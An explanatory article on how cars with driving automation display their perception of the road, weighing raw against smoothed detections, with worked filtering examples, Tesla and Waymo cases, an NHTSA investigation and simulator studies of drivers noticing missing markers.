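# Showing Drivers a Car's Perception Errors or a Smoothed Picture of the Road

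## What the car's picture of the road is for

Many cars that can steer and control their own speed also show the people inside a picture of the car's surroundings, on a screen or on the windshield. Perception software works out where the lanes, vehicles and people are, using data from cameras and, in some cars, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light). The picture shows some of the software's output. The software makes mistakes, and the carmaker has to decide whether to show them in the picture or clean them up first.

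A woman is standing at a curb at dusk as such a car approaches. On a raw display, which shows detections with little filtering, her marker appears, vanishes, briefly returns as a cyclist, changes back to a pedestrian and vanishes again. On a smoothed display, which filters detections over time, she is a steady gray figure at the edge of the street. Both pictures can come from the same software on the same evening. A driver with the raw display can notice that the car has trouble with this pedestrian, if they are looking at the screen and don't mistake the flicker for a screen fault. The smoothed display hides that trouble, so the driver may conclude that the car detects people very reliably. But the software may have tracked the woman well enough for the car to pass her safely, in which case the flicker was only a distraction.

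### Where the picture appears

A Tesla Model 3 shows its picture of the road on the center touchscreen. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, the chapter of Tesla's manual on the feature that steers and brakes on city streets and highways, lists the roadway, vehicles, pedestrians, curbs, bicyclists "and more" as the picture's contents, with highlights on the objects the feature is controlling for at that moment. The driver can enlarge the picture to fill the screen. In the Model S, according to the chapter of the same name in that car's manual, the picture appears in the instrument cluster behind the steering wheel. BMW's Assisted Driving View also uses the instrument cluster, and animates a lane change while the car makes it.

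A head-up display reflects images off the windshield so that they seem to float over the road. Audi's *Augmented reality head-up display* describes one that puts a colored stripe on the vehicle ahead when the car is regulating its distance from that vehicle. Tesla draws far more, showing a whole street rather than marking one car. Audi's software also predicts the car's own movement so that the stripe doesn't jump when the car hits a pothole or brakes hard. This steadies the image but doesn't affect whether the software was right about the vehicle ahead. The Chinese maker Zeekr has an overlay that can mark obstacles the radar detects in fog, according to iF Design's *Zeekr immersive AR HUD* (2026). The driver may be unable to check such a marker, because the obstacle is hard to see.

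Tesla cautions that the picture "may not be a holistic representation" of everything the feature takes into account. BMW's manual, in the copy at ManualsLib (2021), states more bluntly that "the system may indicate something wrong." Because Tesla's picture may leave out things the software is using, a driver who notices that a parked van is missing from the screen can't tell whether the software failed to detect the van or is taking it into account without drawing it.

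### Four kinds of error

A perception error is a mismatch between what is on the road and what the car's perception software reports. Its various forms look quite different to a driver.

A missed detection is a real object that the software does not report. Volvo Cars' *Detection of surroundings and traffic* lists many road users that can cause detection problems, including pedestrians shorter than 80 cm, such as toddlers, and people whose clothing or load changes their silhouette. Someone carrying a sheet of plywood might be in the second group. The screen shows empty road where the missed object is, so the driver can only find the error by looking up and comparing the road with the picture.

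A false detection occurs when the software reports an object that is not there. CleanTechnica's *Can Tesla Vision See Dead People* (2022) described a TikTok video of a Tesla rolling slowly past a cemetery. About eight seconds in, a pedestrian appears on the car's screen and then shows up in several places, although nobody is visible to the naked eye.

In a misclassification, the software detects a real object but labels it as the wrong kind. Futurism described a video from a Tesla Model Y waiting at a railroad crossing, where the screen showed the passing train first as semi-trailers and then as a line of very long cars. The software still detected something large crossing the road, which is most of the information a car needs while waiting there.

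An object's marker flickers when it appears, vanishes or changes type from moment to moment. In the best-known case, a Tesla driver got stuck behind a horse-drawn carriage on a highway outside Zurich and filmed the screen. Business Insider's *Video appears to show a Tesla's Autopilot system confusing horse-drawn carriage* reports that the screen showed the carriage as a car, then as a person, sometimes on foot behind a car or a truck, and also as a lone truck, which at one point spun around to face the Tesla. The article adds that it was unclear whether the designers had included horse-drawn carriages among the things the system can detect. If they had not, the result was funny partly because the software could only choose from the categories it had.

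Clips like these show that such errors reach the screens of ordinary cars, and that a spectacular one can be harmless. *Tesla FSD AI Misclassifies Horse-Drawn Carriage as Truck During Test Drive* (2022), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, records no accident or injury from the misclassification. The clips can't be used to estimate how common such errors are, since people post them because they are funny.

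A consequential error is a perception error that would change how the car drives. One occurred on March 18, 2018, when a test vehicle of the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the automated driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash. The system classified her first as a vehicle, and later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist. It never correctly predicted her path and did not slow the car in response to her. When the system determined, 1.2 seconds before impact, that a collision was imminent, its design left the response to the human operator in the driver's seat.

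On a screen, the carriage outside Zurich and the woman in Tempe could have looked much alike, each a single object given several labels in a few seconds. A driver who sees a label change cannot tell from that alone whether the car is about to do something dangerous. A better picture would not have helped the operator in Tempe, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down from about 6 seconds before the crash until about 1 second before it, almost the whole time there was an error to see.

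### Supervising and riding

How a person can use the picture depends on their job in the car. The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a one-page chart from an American public-education campaign, lists what the person in the driver's seat must do at each level. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed at the same time, but the person is still driving, even with their feet off the pedals. They must supervise constantly and steer, brake or accelerate as needed. At Levels 4 and 5 the automation never requires anyone to take over. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, summarizes this as "system drives, you ride." Despite its name, Tesla's feature puts the owner in the Level 2 role, and according to the manual they are driving the car "at all times".

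UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations rules for approving Level 2 systems, keeps the driver responsible throughout, even as the systems become more capable. It also warns that the better the system, the more likely drivers are to trust it to work every time, and the less closely they supervise it. In January 2026 delegates endorsed further rules that allow a car to start overtaking without asking the driver to confirm. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), a critical response from the European Transport Safety Council, points out that the driver stays fully responsible for those maneuvers too. A driver who did not start the maneuver has even more reason to want to know whether the software has detected a motorcycle in the next lane.

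The 2024 text requires carmakers to give drivers enough information to supervise, but its list of required information does not include a picture of detected objects. The list covers whether assistance is active, what maneuver is under way or intended, what the driver must do, which limits the system has reached or is approaching, and any failure it has detected. The text also excludes the dashboard and instrument panel from the areas where a driver's gaze counts as being on the task. Above 10 km/h, the system must warn a driver within five seconds of their gaze leaving the relevant areas. A supervising driver therefore sees a picture in the cluster only in glances, and won't notice if a marker disappears and returns between them. A windshield overlay avoids this problem because it sits where the driver should already be looking.

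In a driverless taxi, by contrast, the picture is meant to keep passengers informed and comfortable. Waymo (2019), which runs such a service, described riders who might be texting or resting their eyes. Its screen shows them a simplified view of what the sensors pick up, plus messages such as "yielding to pedestrians" when the car stops for longer than usual. A Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal (2017) described an early Waymo mockup as an effort to give people confidence that the car was competent and in control.

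In Google Design's *Trusting Driverless Cars*, Ryan Powell, who led design research at Waymo, describes how the company changed its passenger screen to reassure riders. Early versions drew nearby traffic from the lidar's laser points. Because a laser reflects only off the surfaces that face it, the other cars looked half-drawn, "almost like an error". Nothing was wrong with the detections, but the team worried that riders would doubt how well the technology understood its surroundings, and replaced those cars with flat blue rectangles. Waymo kept the laser points for pedestrians and cyclists because riders liked seeing arms and legs move, so reassurance does not always require hiding the sensor data.

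The blue rectangle seems a sensible choice for passengers, because a passenger who starts to doubt the car can do little except feel worse. A Level 2 driver can brake, but the same rectangle hides how much of the other vehicle the sensors actually detected. Showing the flicker in the sensors' detections might help that driver and needlessly frighten a passenger. Applying a finding about passengers to people who have to supervise the car therefore requires an argument, however solid the finding is.

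### Trust, awareness and silent failure

A supervising driver needs what is usually called calibrated trust. *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load* (Colley, Eder and colleagues, 2021) describes this as trust appropriate to the capabilities of the automation. Trust calibration is the process of bringing a person's trust into line with what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds what the system can do, while undertrust falls short of it and leads people to leave a useful system switched off. Few drivers will ever understand a perception network, which makes their trust important. *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of how people come to rely on machines, explains that trust guides people's reliance when a system is too complex, or its situations too unexpected, for them to understand it completely.

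To supervise a car well, a driver has to know where its limits lie. A driver's trust could be roughly calibrated overall and still be wrong in particular places. The driver might watch anxiously on an empty motorway, where the car does well, and relax near a school, where it does not.

Situation awareness, unlike calibration, is about the road rather than the car. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), a paper on driver displays, uses the standard definition, which is noticing what is around, understanding what it means and foreseeing what it will do next. A picture of detected objects mainly helps with noticing, while a line showing the car's planned path helps with foreseeing. A driver can have good awareness but poor calibration, for example by knowing exactly where a cyclist is without realizing that the software has lost track of her.

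That gap becomes dangerous in a silent failure, in which the automation mishandles a hazard and gives no warning. Wang and colleagues trace such failures to software that either does not detect the hazard or plans a path that conflicts with it. In both cases, the car issues no takeover request, the signal that asks a driver to resume control. Their example of the first kind is a pedestrian with no box drawn around them while the car's planned path runs straight through the spot where they stand. A driver who notices the missing box gets a warning that the car could not give, because it had not detected the pedestrian. A display that shows only detections, raw or smoothed, will not reveal the second kind, because a pedestrian may appear steady and correctly labeled while the car fails to plan for them.

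### Two separate claims

The case for raw displays usually conflates two ideas. The first is that visible errors teach drivers the automation's limits. Colley and colleagues argue that a person who can see wrong categories and rapid changes learns when the vehicle is uncertain, and that this calibrates trust instead of merely raising it. They were writing about highly automated vehicles, whose passengers do not need to intervene. To learn from an error, a Level 2 driver has to be looking when it appears, compare it with the road, attribute it to the perception software and not the screen, and draw a conclusion that is neither too broad nor too narrow, such as "this car struggles with people pushing bicycles at night". If most of the errors drivers notice turn out not to matter, they may stop paying attention to them, which is the worry about alarm fatigue.

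The other claim is that a polished picture makes people think the car perceives the road better than it does. It concerns how the drawing affects people's beliefs, whatever errors the car makes. "Polished" can mean steady, realistic or both, and a designer can vary the two independently, for example by showing a pedestrian as a plain box that never flickers.

Either claim could be true without the other. Drivers might learn from visible errors but judge a car by how smoothly it brakes, not by how polished its graphics look. Drivers with a raw display would then learn from it, while those with a smoothed display would miss that lesson but wouldn't be misled by the graphics. Alternatively, realistic scenes might impress drivers, while flickering markers just look to them like a cheap screen and teach them nothing. A maker could then reduce overtrust by drawing a plainer picture, or none at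 all, but showing the errors wouldn't help.

The claims also need different evidence. Establishing the first requires showing that drivers with a raw display can tell the situations the car handles from those it does not, and that they step in accordingly. Lower trust would not be enough, since those drivers might trust the car less everywhere and still not know where it fails. Establishing the second requires showing that drivers with a polished display trust the car beyond what it can do, not only that they trust it more.

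## How detections are filtered before the driver sees them

A detection goes through several steps before it appears as a marker on the screen, and each step can remove, add or delay an error. A driver who tries to learn the car's limits from the display sees the combined result of every step, including steps that may not affect how the car drives.

### From camera frame to marker

Carmakers arrange the processing steps differently, and a single neural network may do several at once, but a typical system starts with a detector. In each of the many still images, or frames, that the camera delivers every second, the detector proposes objects and gives each one a position, a category and a confidence score, which estimates how likely the detection is to be correct. This estimate may be wrong; perhaps only 65% of the detections that score 0.8 are real objects. Missed detections, false detections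 and misclassifications can all start at this step, and they cause flicker when they come and go between frames.

The software then discards every detection whose score falls below a threshold. Suppose the woman at the curb scores 0.54, 0.47, 0.52 and 0.46 in four successive frames. With a threshold of 0.5, she is present, absent, present and absent. The threshold causes most of this flicker, since the detector's output hardly changed. Lowering it to 0.4 would keep her on the screen, along with more shadows and mailboxes that the detector mistook for people. Raising it would remove those errors but also remove her. A carmaker can also set a stricter threshold for the screen than for the driving software, but then the car may slow for something the driver never sees on the screen.

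Tracking links the detections in successive frames into one object with a position and a speed. A tracker usually waits for several detections before it accepts a new object. This hides brief false detections, but it also delays the display of real objects, because the first frames of a child running out from behind a van look much like a false detection. The tracker can also choose an object's category by majority. If the detector labels an object a pedestrian in nine frames and a cyclist in one, the display keeps showing a pedestrian. When most of the labels are wrong, the same rule hides the correct ones. Tracking can also create a new error by joining the detections of two people into a single person.

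When the detections stop, the tracker can keep the object for a while and predict where it has moved. This is often sensible, since a pedestrian who walks behind a parked van is still there. But the screen then shows a position that no camera confirms, and if she turns around behind the van, her marker keeps moving in her original direction. Keeping objects this way hides missed detections and delays the removal of objects that have gone.

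The screen also has a limited set of 3D models to draw with. *All Tesla FSD Visualizations and What They Mean* (Cristovao, 2022), a guide on a Tesla fan site, lists seven vehicle types that Tesla's display used at the time, from motorcycles to buses. The software stretched or shrank these stock models to fit the size it had calculated, so a short bus appeared as a squashed version of the full-length one. The display showed every traffic light with three lamps, however many the real one had. An orange cone on the screen could represent a cone, a construction barrel or sometimes a mailbox.

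When the screen draws a train as a row of trucks, the car may have misclassified the train, or the display may only lack an image of one, since none of the seven types was a train or a horse-drawn carriage. Tesla reduced this problem in 2022 by adding a marker for unidentified objects, which Cristovao describes as a pile of debris whose shape does not match the real object. The marker shows the driver that the car has detected something it cannot identify, which would have been hidden if the screen had drawn the closest match, such as a truck.

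The last step draws and moves the models, as plain shapes or with game-engine graphics. It can slide a marker smoothly between two reported positions, which hides small jumps but adds a slight lag. It can also add detail that the sensors did not supply. Tesla's screen animated walking pedestrians, and the moving legs were presumably part of the stock model. Waymo showed its riders laser points that traced the real movement of limbs. Tesla's screen also sometimes drew a stop line at a junction that had none painted on the road.

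### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and treats frames as independent, meaning that a miss in one frame does not make a miss in the next more likely. The detector processes ten frames a second. It detects one pedestrian in 70% of frames and another, in a dark coat, in 30%. At a spot where nobody is standing, it reports a person in 5% of frames.

Under a voting rule, the screen shows an object if the software detected it in at least 3 of the last 5 frames. For a detection rate of *p* per frame, the chance that the object is shown is 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵, where the three terms cover exactly three, four and five detections. With *p* = 0.7, they add up to 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17, or about 84%.

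Under a holding rule, an object appears on the screen after one detection and stays there until the detector misses it 10 frames in a row. It is therefore absent only when the detector has missed it in all of the last 10 frames, and the probability of that is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. For the pedestrian in the dark coat, this is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

| | Raw display | Voting rule (3 of last 5) | Holding rule (10 misses to remove) |
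|---|---|---|---|
| Well-seen pedestrian | 70% of the time | 84% | over 99.9% |
| Weakly seen pedestrian | 30% | 16% | 97% |
| False detection | 5% | 0.1% | 40% |

Both rules produce a steadier picture, but the voting rule nearly removes the weakly detected pedestrian from the screen, while the holding rule makes her look almost as solid as the pedestrian the detector finds more than twice as often. With the holding rule, a driver could no longer tell that the car has trouble detecting one of them. That rule also turns a stray false detection into a figure that is on the screen 40% of the time.

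The raw display is hard to read. A marker appears or disappears when detection changes from one frame to the next, which has a probability of 2*p*(1 − *p*) per frame. For each pedestrian this is 0.42, or about four changes a second. Because the two markers flicker equally often, a driver could tell which pedestrian the car was close to missing only by judging what share of the time each marker was visible. Voting cuts the flicker to about one change a second. Under the holding rule, the weakly seen pedestrian disappears about once every 12 seconds, for a third of a second on average, which a driver glancing at the display would almost certainly miss.

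The delays are short but long enough to matter. Even with perfect detection, the voting rule shows a new object two frames later than a raw display would, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 3 meters in that time. The holding rule keeps a marker in place for one second after the last detection, during which the same car travels about 14 meters.

Errors in consecutive real frames are not independent. A dark coat against a dark hedge is just as hard to detect a tenth of a second later, so misses come in long runs, and the weakly seen pedestrian would drop out under the holding rule more than 3% of the time. The detector may also mistake a life-size photograph on a bus shelter for a real person in frame after frame, and this false detection would pass any vote. Voting therefore removes brief, random errors much better than persistent ones.

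How much the driver loses through this filtering depends on what data the driving software uses. If it uses the same filtered list of objects as the screen, a false detection that fails the vote would not have made the car brake, so the driver loses little when it is hidden. A real pedestrian whose detection fails the vote would be missing from the software's list too, so her absence from the screen would accurately warn the driver that the software is not accounting for her. If the driving software uses other data, neither conclusion holds.

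### The road, the driving software and the screen

The screen can show something different from what the driving software uses, and either can differ from what is on the road.

The screen sometimes omits things that the software has correctly detected. According to Cristovao, Teslas reacted to speed bumps for several software versions before the screen showed them, and in 2022 they could detect emergency vehicles that the screen did not yet show as emergency vehicles.

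The screen can also accurately show what the software detected when the detection itself is wrong. Futurism's *Watch Tesla Autopilot Get Bamboozled by a Truck Hauling Traffic Lights* (2021) mentions a Tesla that mistook a stop sign printed on a billboard for a real one. If its screen drew the sign, a driver could have caught the mistake by looking up at the road.

A screen can show the road correctly while the driving software's picture of it is wrong. If the screen uses the holding rule and the driving software requires fresh detections, the pedestrian in the dark coat stays on the screen, but much of the time the car is driving without taking her into account. The result could be a failure that the driver cannot see on the screen, and it would be hard to document because a video of the screen would look normal.

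The truck in the article's title shows how what is on the road, what the screen displays and what the car does can differ. A Model 3 owner was using Tesla's Autopilot on a highway at over 80 mph when the screen began to draw an endless trail of traffic lights that seemed to shoot out of the truck ahead. A follow-up video revealed that the truck was carrying deactivated traffic lights. The screen showed a highway lined with signals, but the car drove on without trying to stop.

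The trail probably appeared because the software treats traffic lights as fixed to the ground. Each new detection would then have added another light to the road on the screen as the truck carried the real ones forward. Futurism took the episode as a sign that Tesla was not ready for full autonomy, since the system could not tell that the lights were cargo. But the detector had correctly recognized real traffic lights, and because they were unlit, the car had no red signal to obey. A driver who concluded from the screen that the car was about to brake hard would have been wrong that time. The screen couldn't show whether the car would also have ignored the cargo if one of the lamps had been lit.

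### How complete is a simple status light?

Outsiders can rarely compare what a production car shows with what its software perceives, because carmakers keep the perception data private. In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) found a way to approach this comparison for lane keeping assist, which steers a car back toward the middle of its lane. Cars with this feature show the driver whether they currently detect the lane markings. This status covers lanes, not objects, and is about the simplest display a car can have.

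The study covers 39,800 seconds of real driving in 13 Toyota, Hyundai and Honda models, counting Lexus as Toyota. It took the displayed status from each car's internal data network. A separate windshield device, made by comma.ai, monitored the same road and recorded its own confidence levels for the lane lines. The clips came from a collection of difficult driving, so the rates do not represent ordinary driving.

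Nobody had recorded when the markings were hard to see, so Yang and colleagues estimated this with a latent-class model, which medical researchers use to evaluate imperfect tests when no perfect one exists. The three "tests" were a status of "not detected", low confidence reported by the windshield device, and a hard steering input by the driver within the next three seconds. Each test's sensitivity is the share of seconds with hard-to-see markings in which it gives a positive result, and its specificity is the share of other seconds in which it gives a negative result. Fitting the model means finding the rates that best reproduce how often each combination of the three signals occurred.

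In some seconds, the status is "detected", the device's confidence is low and the driver does not steer hard. With the study's rounded estimates, the chance that a second is degraded and has this pattern is 0.13 × 0.53 × 0.80 × 0.71, or about 0.039. The first factor is the share of all seconds that are degraded, and the others are the chances of each signal in a degraded second. The chance that a second is not degraded and has this pattern is 0.87 × 0.84 × 0.01 × 0.94, or about 0.007. Under the model, about 85% of the seconds with this pattern are therefore degraded.

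Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the signals' errors are independent given the true state. That is doubtful, because a stretch of road that is hard for one camera is probably hard for another. Three yes-or-no signals provide just enough information to fit the model, which leaves none to test this assumption. Yang and colleagues reran the model with several assumed levels of correlation between the status and the device. If the two tend to fail together, the main estimate would overstate the status's accuracy, because a model that assumes independence treats their agreement as evidence that they are right.

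In the main estimate, the status was "not detected" in 47% of degraded seconds, with a 95% confidence interval from 34% to 62%. The reruns gave estimates between 39% and 45%. By a simpler measure that needs no model, the status never showed a problem in half of the episodes in which the device's confidence stayed low for at least two seconds. When it did show one, it usually did so at once, so it more often missed a problem entirely than showed it late. The status also gave many apparent false alarms, since only 30% of the "not detected" seconds were degraded.

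These figures depend heavily on the windshield device, whose confidence closely tracks the estimated hidden state. Low confidence in that device does not prove that the car's own camera was performing poorly, and in some of the silent seconds the factory system may have had the better view. The study is good evidence that the two systems often disagree, but weaker evidence about which was right.

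It also suggests how much the maker's own reporting rules matter. Honda's status reported 79% of degraded seconds, against 46% for Toyota and 44% for Hyundai. A statistical model given only the vehicle's identity predicted the status nearly as well as one also given the markings, light, traffic and speed (0.73 against 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Toyota's status read "not detected" in 31% of seconds on clear markings but only 21% on faded ones. The status switched off about as often on both, but seemed to switch back on sooner when the markings were faded. The comparison between makes is rough because there was only one Honda model and the cars drove in different places.

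In 78% of the silent seconds, when the status read "detected" but the device's confidence was low, the driver was already steering, usually through a sharp turn. In the rest, Yang and colleagues judged from the light steering force that the driver was not in control. Over the next three seconds, the car's position in its lane varied about 60% more than it did after seconds when both the status and the device's confidence indicated a visible lane, after adjusting for speed, curves and vehicle model. Some of the extra movement may be measurement noise, because the position came from the same device while its confidence in the lane lines was low. The difference was just as large on clear markings and in daylight, which is some evidence against this, although the device's confidence was low in those seconds too.

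Nobody recorded whether the drivers looked at the status. The 47% also can't be assumed to apply to pictures of pedestrians and cars, because these involve many objects at once and different software.

### How closely Tesla's picture follows its driving software

Most of the online clips show Tesla's picture, and its link to the driving software has changed since many of them appeared. In 2022, Cristovao wrote that the picture did not correspond one-to-one to what the car could detect and use, but that Tesla kept the two closely coupled so drivers would understand what the car could see.

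Tesla's account of its software at the time makes that plausible. In *CVPR'23 WAD Keynote*, Ashok Elluswamy (2023) described networks that detected lanes, traffic lights and moving objects, and estimated each object's shape, motion and likely future path. Another network estimated the probability that something occupied each small block of space around the car, whether or not the object could be identified. That output would suit a marker for unidentified objects, though Elluswamy did not connect the two. The software used these outputs to plan the car's movements, so the plan could fail to account for a vehicle the networks missed.

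In the same talk, Elluswamy, who now heads Tesla's AI team, showed predictions that looked quite stable and said that no tracking was involved. The network itself combined information over time. When smoothing happens inside a network, a designer can't show drivers the raw detections by switching off a separate filter.

Tesla then replaced much of this arrangement with an end-to-end design, in which one network takes in camera video and other data and directly produces steering and acceleration. Elon Musk said that version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++ code and that version 12 had "basically none of that", as InsideEVs reported from a 2023 demonstration. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla made the change for city driving first and completed the switch at the end of September 2024.

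In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025) said that the network driving the car no longer explicitly detects vehicles or road boundaries. Engineers can still prompt it to output objects, traffic lights and signs, but "the only thing that actually matters in the car is the control actions". The other outputs are auxiliary, though they can help the network learn the right actions. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (February 2026), Elluswamy called such outputs "probes" for studying whether the system understands its surroundings, and said that engineers can attach some of them during training and detach them when the car drives. Elluswamy's June 2026 talk of the same name again described an end-to-end system, with vehicle and traffic-light outputs that developers use for debugging.

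Elluswamy's account of the design does not specify which outputs feed the owner's screen. Tesla's manual indicates some connection between the screen and the driving system, since it describes highlights on the objects that the feature is controlling for. The picture may come from auxiliary outputs of the driving network. If so, the display and the driving share much of their processing, and an object that the shared part misses will probably be absent from both. But the car would not calculate steering and braking from the markers. A missing marker would therefore suggest, but not prove, that the car will ignore the object, and a steady marker would not prove that the car is taking it into account.

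In one of Elluswamy's favorite clips, a Tesla waits for a group of chickens, including one straggler, to cross the road and then drives on. His point was that nobody had to write a chicken detector. In 2022 the only animal Tesla's screen could draw was a dog, so unless Tesla has since added chickens, the car can respond sensibly to an animal that its screen can't show correctly.

The case for learning from visible errors is weaker in an end-to-end car, because a flickering marker may come from an auxiliary output that has little effect on the driving. When a planner works from the reported objects, the same flicker is direct evidence about the planner's input.

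### Warnings when the cameras cannot see

Tesla's cars also have a system that is supposed to alert the driver when glare, fog or dust has degraded the cameras' view. These alerts matter because when the car fails to detect a vehicle, the screen may show only empty road.

The US regulator, NHTSA, investigated this system for 17 months and reported serious concerns in March 2026. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, that involved Full Self-Driving (FSD). In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes, and in each of them FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla concluded that a later update to the warning system might have affected three of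 the nine crashes.

These concerns are not a finding that the cars are defective. NHTSA opened an engineering analysis in response, the next stage of an investigation, covering about 3.2 million vehicles and six more recent incidents. It is examining the warning system as Tesla first deployed it and as later updated. The regulator also believes that crashes may have gone unreported, because limits in Tesla's data prevented a uniform search for them.

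NHTSA's July 2026 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, shows that warnings pass through the same kind of filter as objects. NHTSA asks for the confidence threshold that triggers each alert, and for any trade-offs Tesla observed when it reduced false detections and needless braking in poor visibility. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Without the chime, drivers notice the alert only if they look at the screen. According to the letter, the drivers in the nine crashes may have been unaware that conditions had impaired FSD's ability to detect hazards, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

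Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company more time for some of them. One request is for simulated recreations of what each car's screen would have displayed just before and during the crash. If the marker for the vehicle ahead disappeared several seconds before impact, a driver who could still see that vehicle through the windshield could have noticed that it was missing from the screen, even though the alert system gave no warning. If the marker stayed in place after the driving software had lost the vehicle, the screen gave the driver false reassurance just before the crash.

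## Whether drivers can find the limits from a missing or wrong marker

A marker that disappears several seconds before a crash helps only a driver who notices that it has gone, understands why and brakes. The case for showing errors to a supervising driver rests on five premises:

1. The error appears on the display early enough to matter.
2. The driver is looking at the display while the error is there.
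3. The driver compares the display with the road.
4. The driver takes the mismatch as a limit of the automation and not as a fault of the screen.
5. The driver steps in, or remembers the limit on a later drive.

If any one of these is false, the error doesn't help the driver. Suppose a driver who has completed the earlier steps completes the next one 80% of the time. The driver then completes all five for about one error in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 80% is invented, but the example shows how a fairly attentive driver could fail to benefit from most of the errors on a raw display.

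Drivers could slowly learn the system's limits from a raw display even if it warns them poorly. A driver who notices on Monday that the markers of people in dark coats keep flickering can watch such people more closely on Thursday. This is less demanding than a timely warning because the error does not have to appear early or be dangerous, and a driver who misses two errors out of three can still learn from the third.

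### Whether the driver has time to see the error

A driver can recognize a missing marker as an error only after a working system would have drawn one. While a child is behind a parked van, even a working system would show nobody. Once the child steps out, the driver has little time to spot an error, and the usual delay before a new object appears on the screen shortens that time further. The driver has much longer if the missing marker is for a construction zone at the end of a straight road.

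The driver must also be looking at the center screen. Suppose a driver glances at it for half a second every five seconds, and a marker vanishes for one second at a random moment. The chance that a glance overlaps with the gap is (1 + 0.5)/5, or 30%. If the marker is missing for five seconds, at least one glance is certain to overlap with the gap.

A driver who only glances at the display is thus more likely to see long errors than short ones, while filters such as the voting rule mostly remove short ones. The driver would therefore miss much of what a raw display would show and a filtered one would not. Prolonged flicker is an exception. At the rate in the worked example above, a half-second glance would include about two changes, so a raw display would have a real advantage over the holding rule.

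A windshield overlay depends less on such glances. In *Augmented Reality Head-Up Display*, Feierle, Schlichtherle and Bengler (2022) tested one in a simulator with 52 people, who supervised a partially automated car in a city. The car's speed control and steering each malfunctioned once, without a request to take over. People with the overlay took over sooner, crashed less often and spent a smaller share of their time looking at the instrument cluster than people with a baseline display. Many people in both groups crashed, and those who avoided a crash handled the car equally well with either display.

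The experiment compared two whole displays, so the overlay's advantage may have come from where it showed the information rather than from any errors it showed. The experiment still makes the second premise more plausible for windshields than for touchscreens.

### Why a missing marker is harder to notice than a wrong one

If the screen labels a pedestrian as a cyclist, the driver can spot the error with one look at the same place on the road. If a marker is missing, nothing on the screen shows the driver where to look, so they have to go through the road users they can see and check that each one has a marker.

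*Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), a study of search cues in a headset, describes a standard model for estimating visual search time. A person looking for one object among *n* similar ones needs about *nT*/2 seconds on average, where *T* is the time to check one object, plus a fixed time to confirm the target and respond. The checking time is halved because the searcher finds the target, on average, halfway through.

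Their student participants took about 0.4 seconds per object to compare shapes made of toy bricks. At that rate, finding the one unmarked person among ten would take about 2 seconds, and confirming that everyone is marked would take 4. Checking a single suspicious marker would take 0.4. Drivers can probably spot a missing marker faster than the students could compare shapes, and they can skip people walking away from the road. But they still have to search the scene for a missing marker, which they don't have to do for a wrong one.

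A more basic difficulty is that a driver must already have seen a pedestrian to notice that the pedestrian has no marker. The missing marker can therefore help the driver decide whether to brake at once or wait for the car to do it, but it can't help them notice the hazard. Help with that decision is valuable at Level 2, since a driver who has seen a pedestrian may assume that the car has detected the pedestrian too. A driver who hasn't seen the pedestrian gets no help, because the empty road on the screen matches what they already believe. Markers on other objects may also draw the driver's eyes away from the pedestrian. Warden and colleagues cite military experiments by Yeh and Wickens in which people with headset cues more often overlooked important threats that had no cue.

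An empty spot on the screen is also ambiguous, because the car may have missed an object or the display may not draw that kind of object. Labeling a pedestrian "cyclist", however, is an error regardless of which kinds of objects the display can draw.

On a raw display, flicker can make a missed detection easier to notice. A marker that comes and goes shows the driver where to look, and its return proves that the display can draw the object. This works only if the software detects the object some of the time. A pedestrian whom the detector misses in every frame is absent from both raw and smoothed displays.

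### A simulator test with missing boxes

The silent-failure experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closest to testing whether drivers benefit from missing markers. In a moving-base simulator, 48 drivers supervised a Level 2 car on a city route and had to take over when it went wrong. The drivers were aged 23 to 42, half were women, and all owned a car with driving automation or said they were familiar with it.

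Each driver had one of four displays, projected as if on the windshield. One group of 12 saw no added information. A second group saw labeled boxes around the objects the car had detected. The boxes were blue for pedestrians, red for vehicles and obstacles, and yellow for signs and traffic lights. A third group saw a green line showing the car's planned path over the next three to five seconds, with shading for its safety margin. The last group saw both the boxes and the path. Half of each group drove by day and half at night.

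Every driver met six silent failures, one of each kind. In three, the hazard was in plain view: a pedestrian crossing against a red light, a parked car pulling out, and a construction zone. In the other three, something hid the hazard at first. One pedestrian came out from behind an advertising board, another came out from behind a parked vehicle, and trees and fences blocked the view at a junction where the car was turning left. Depending on the display, the boxes omitted the hazard, the planned path ran through it, or both.

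The experimenters drove the route themselves, recorded it and laid the boxes over the recording without using a detector. They designed the boxes not to flicker. The drivers with boxes therefore saw a steady picture, unlike that of a raw display, from which the experimenters had removed one object.

After each event, the drivers rated their own situation awareness on a ten-item questionnaire. The highest possible rating was 7, and the average over all drivers was 5.2. Drivers who saw only the boxes rated their awareness 0.61 points higher than those with no display (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 1.04), and 0.45 points higher than those who saw both the boxes and the path.

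The second difference is surprising, because the combination was meant to make failures obvious. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of information together overloaded drivers or interfered with each other. That is plausible, but they did not analyze workload as an outcome.

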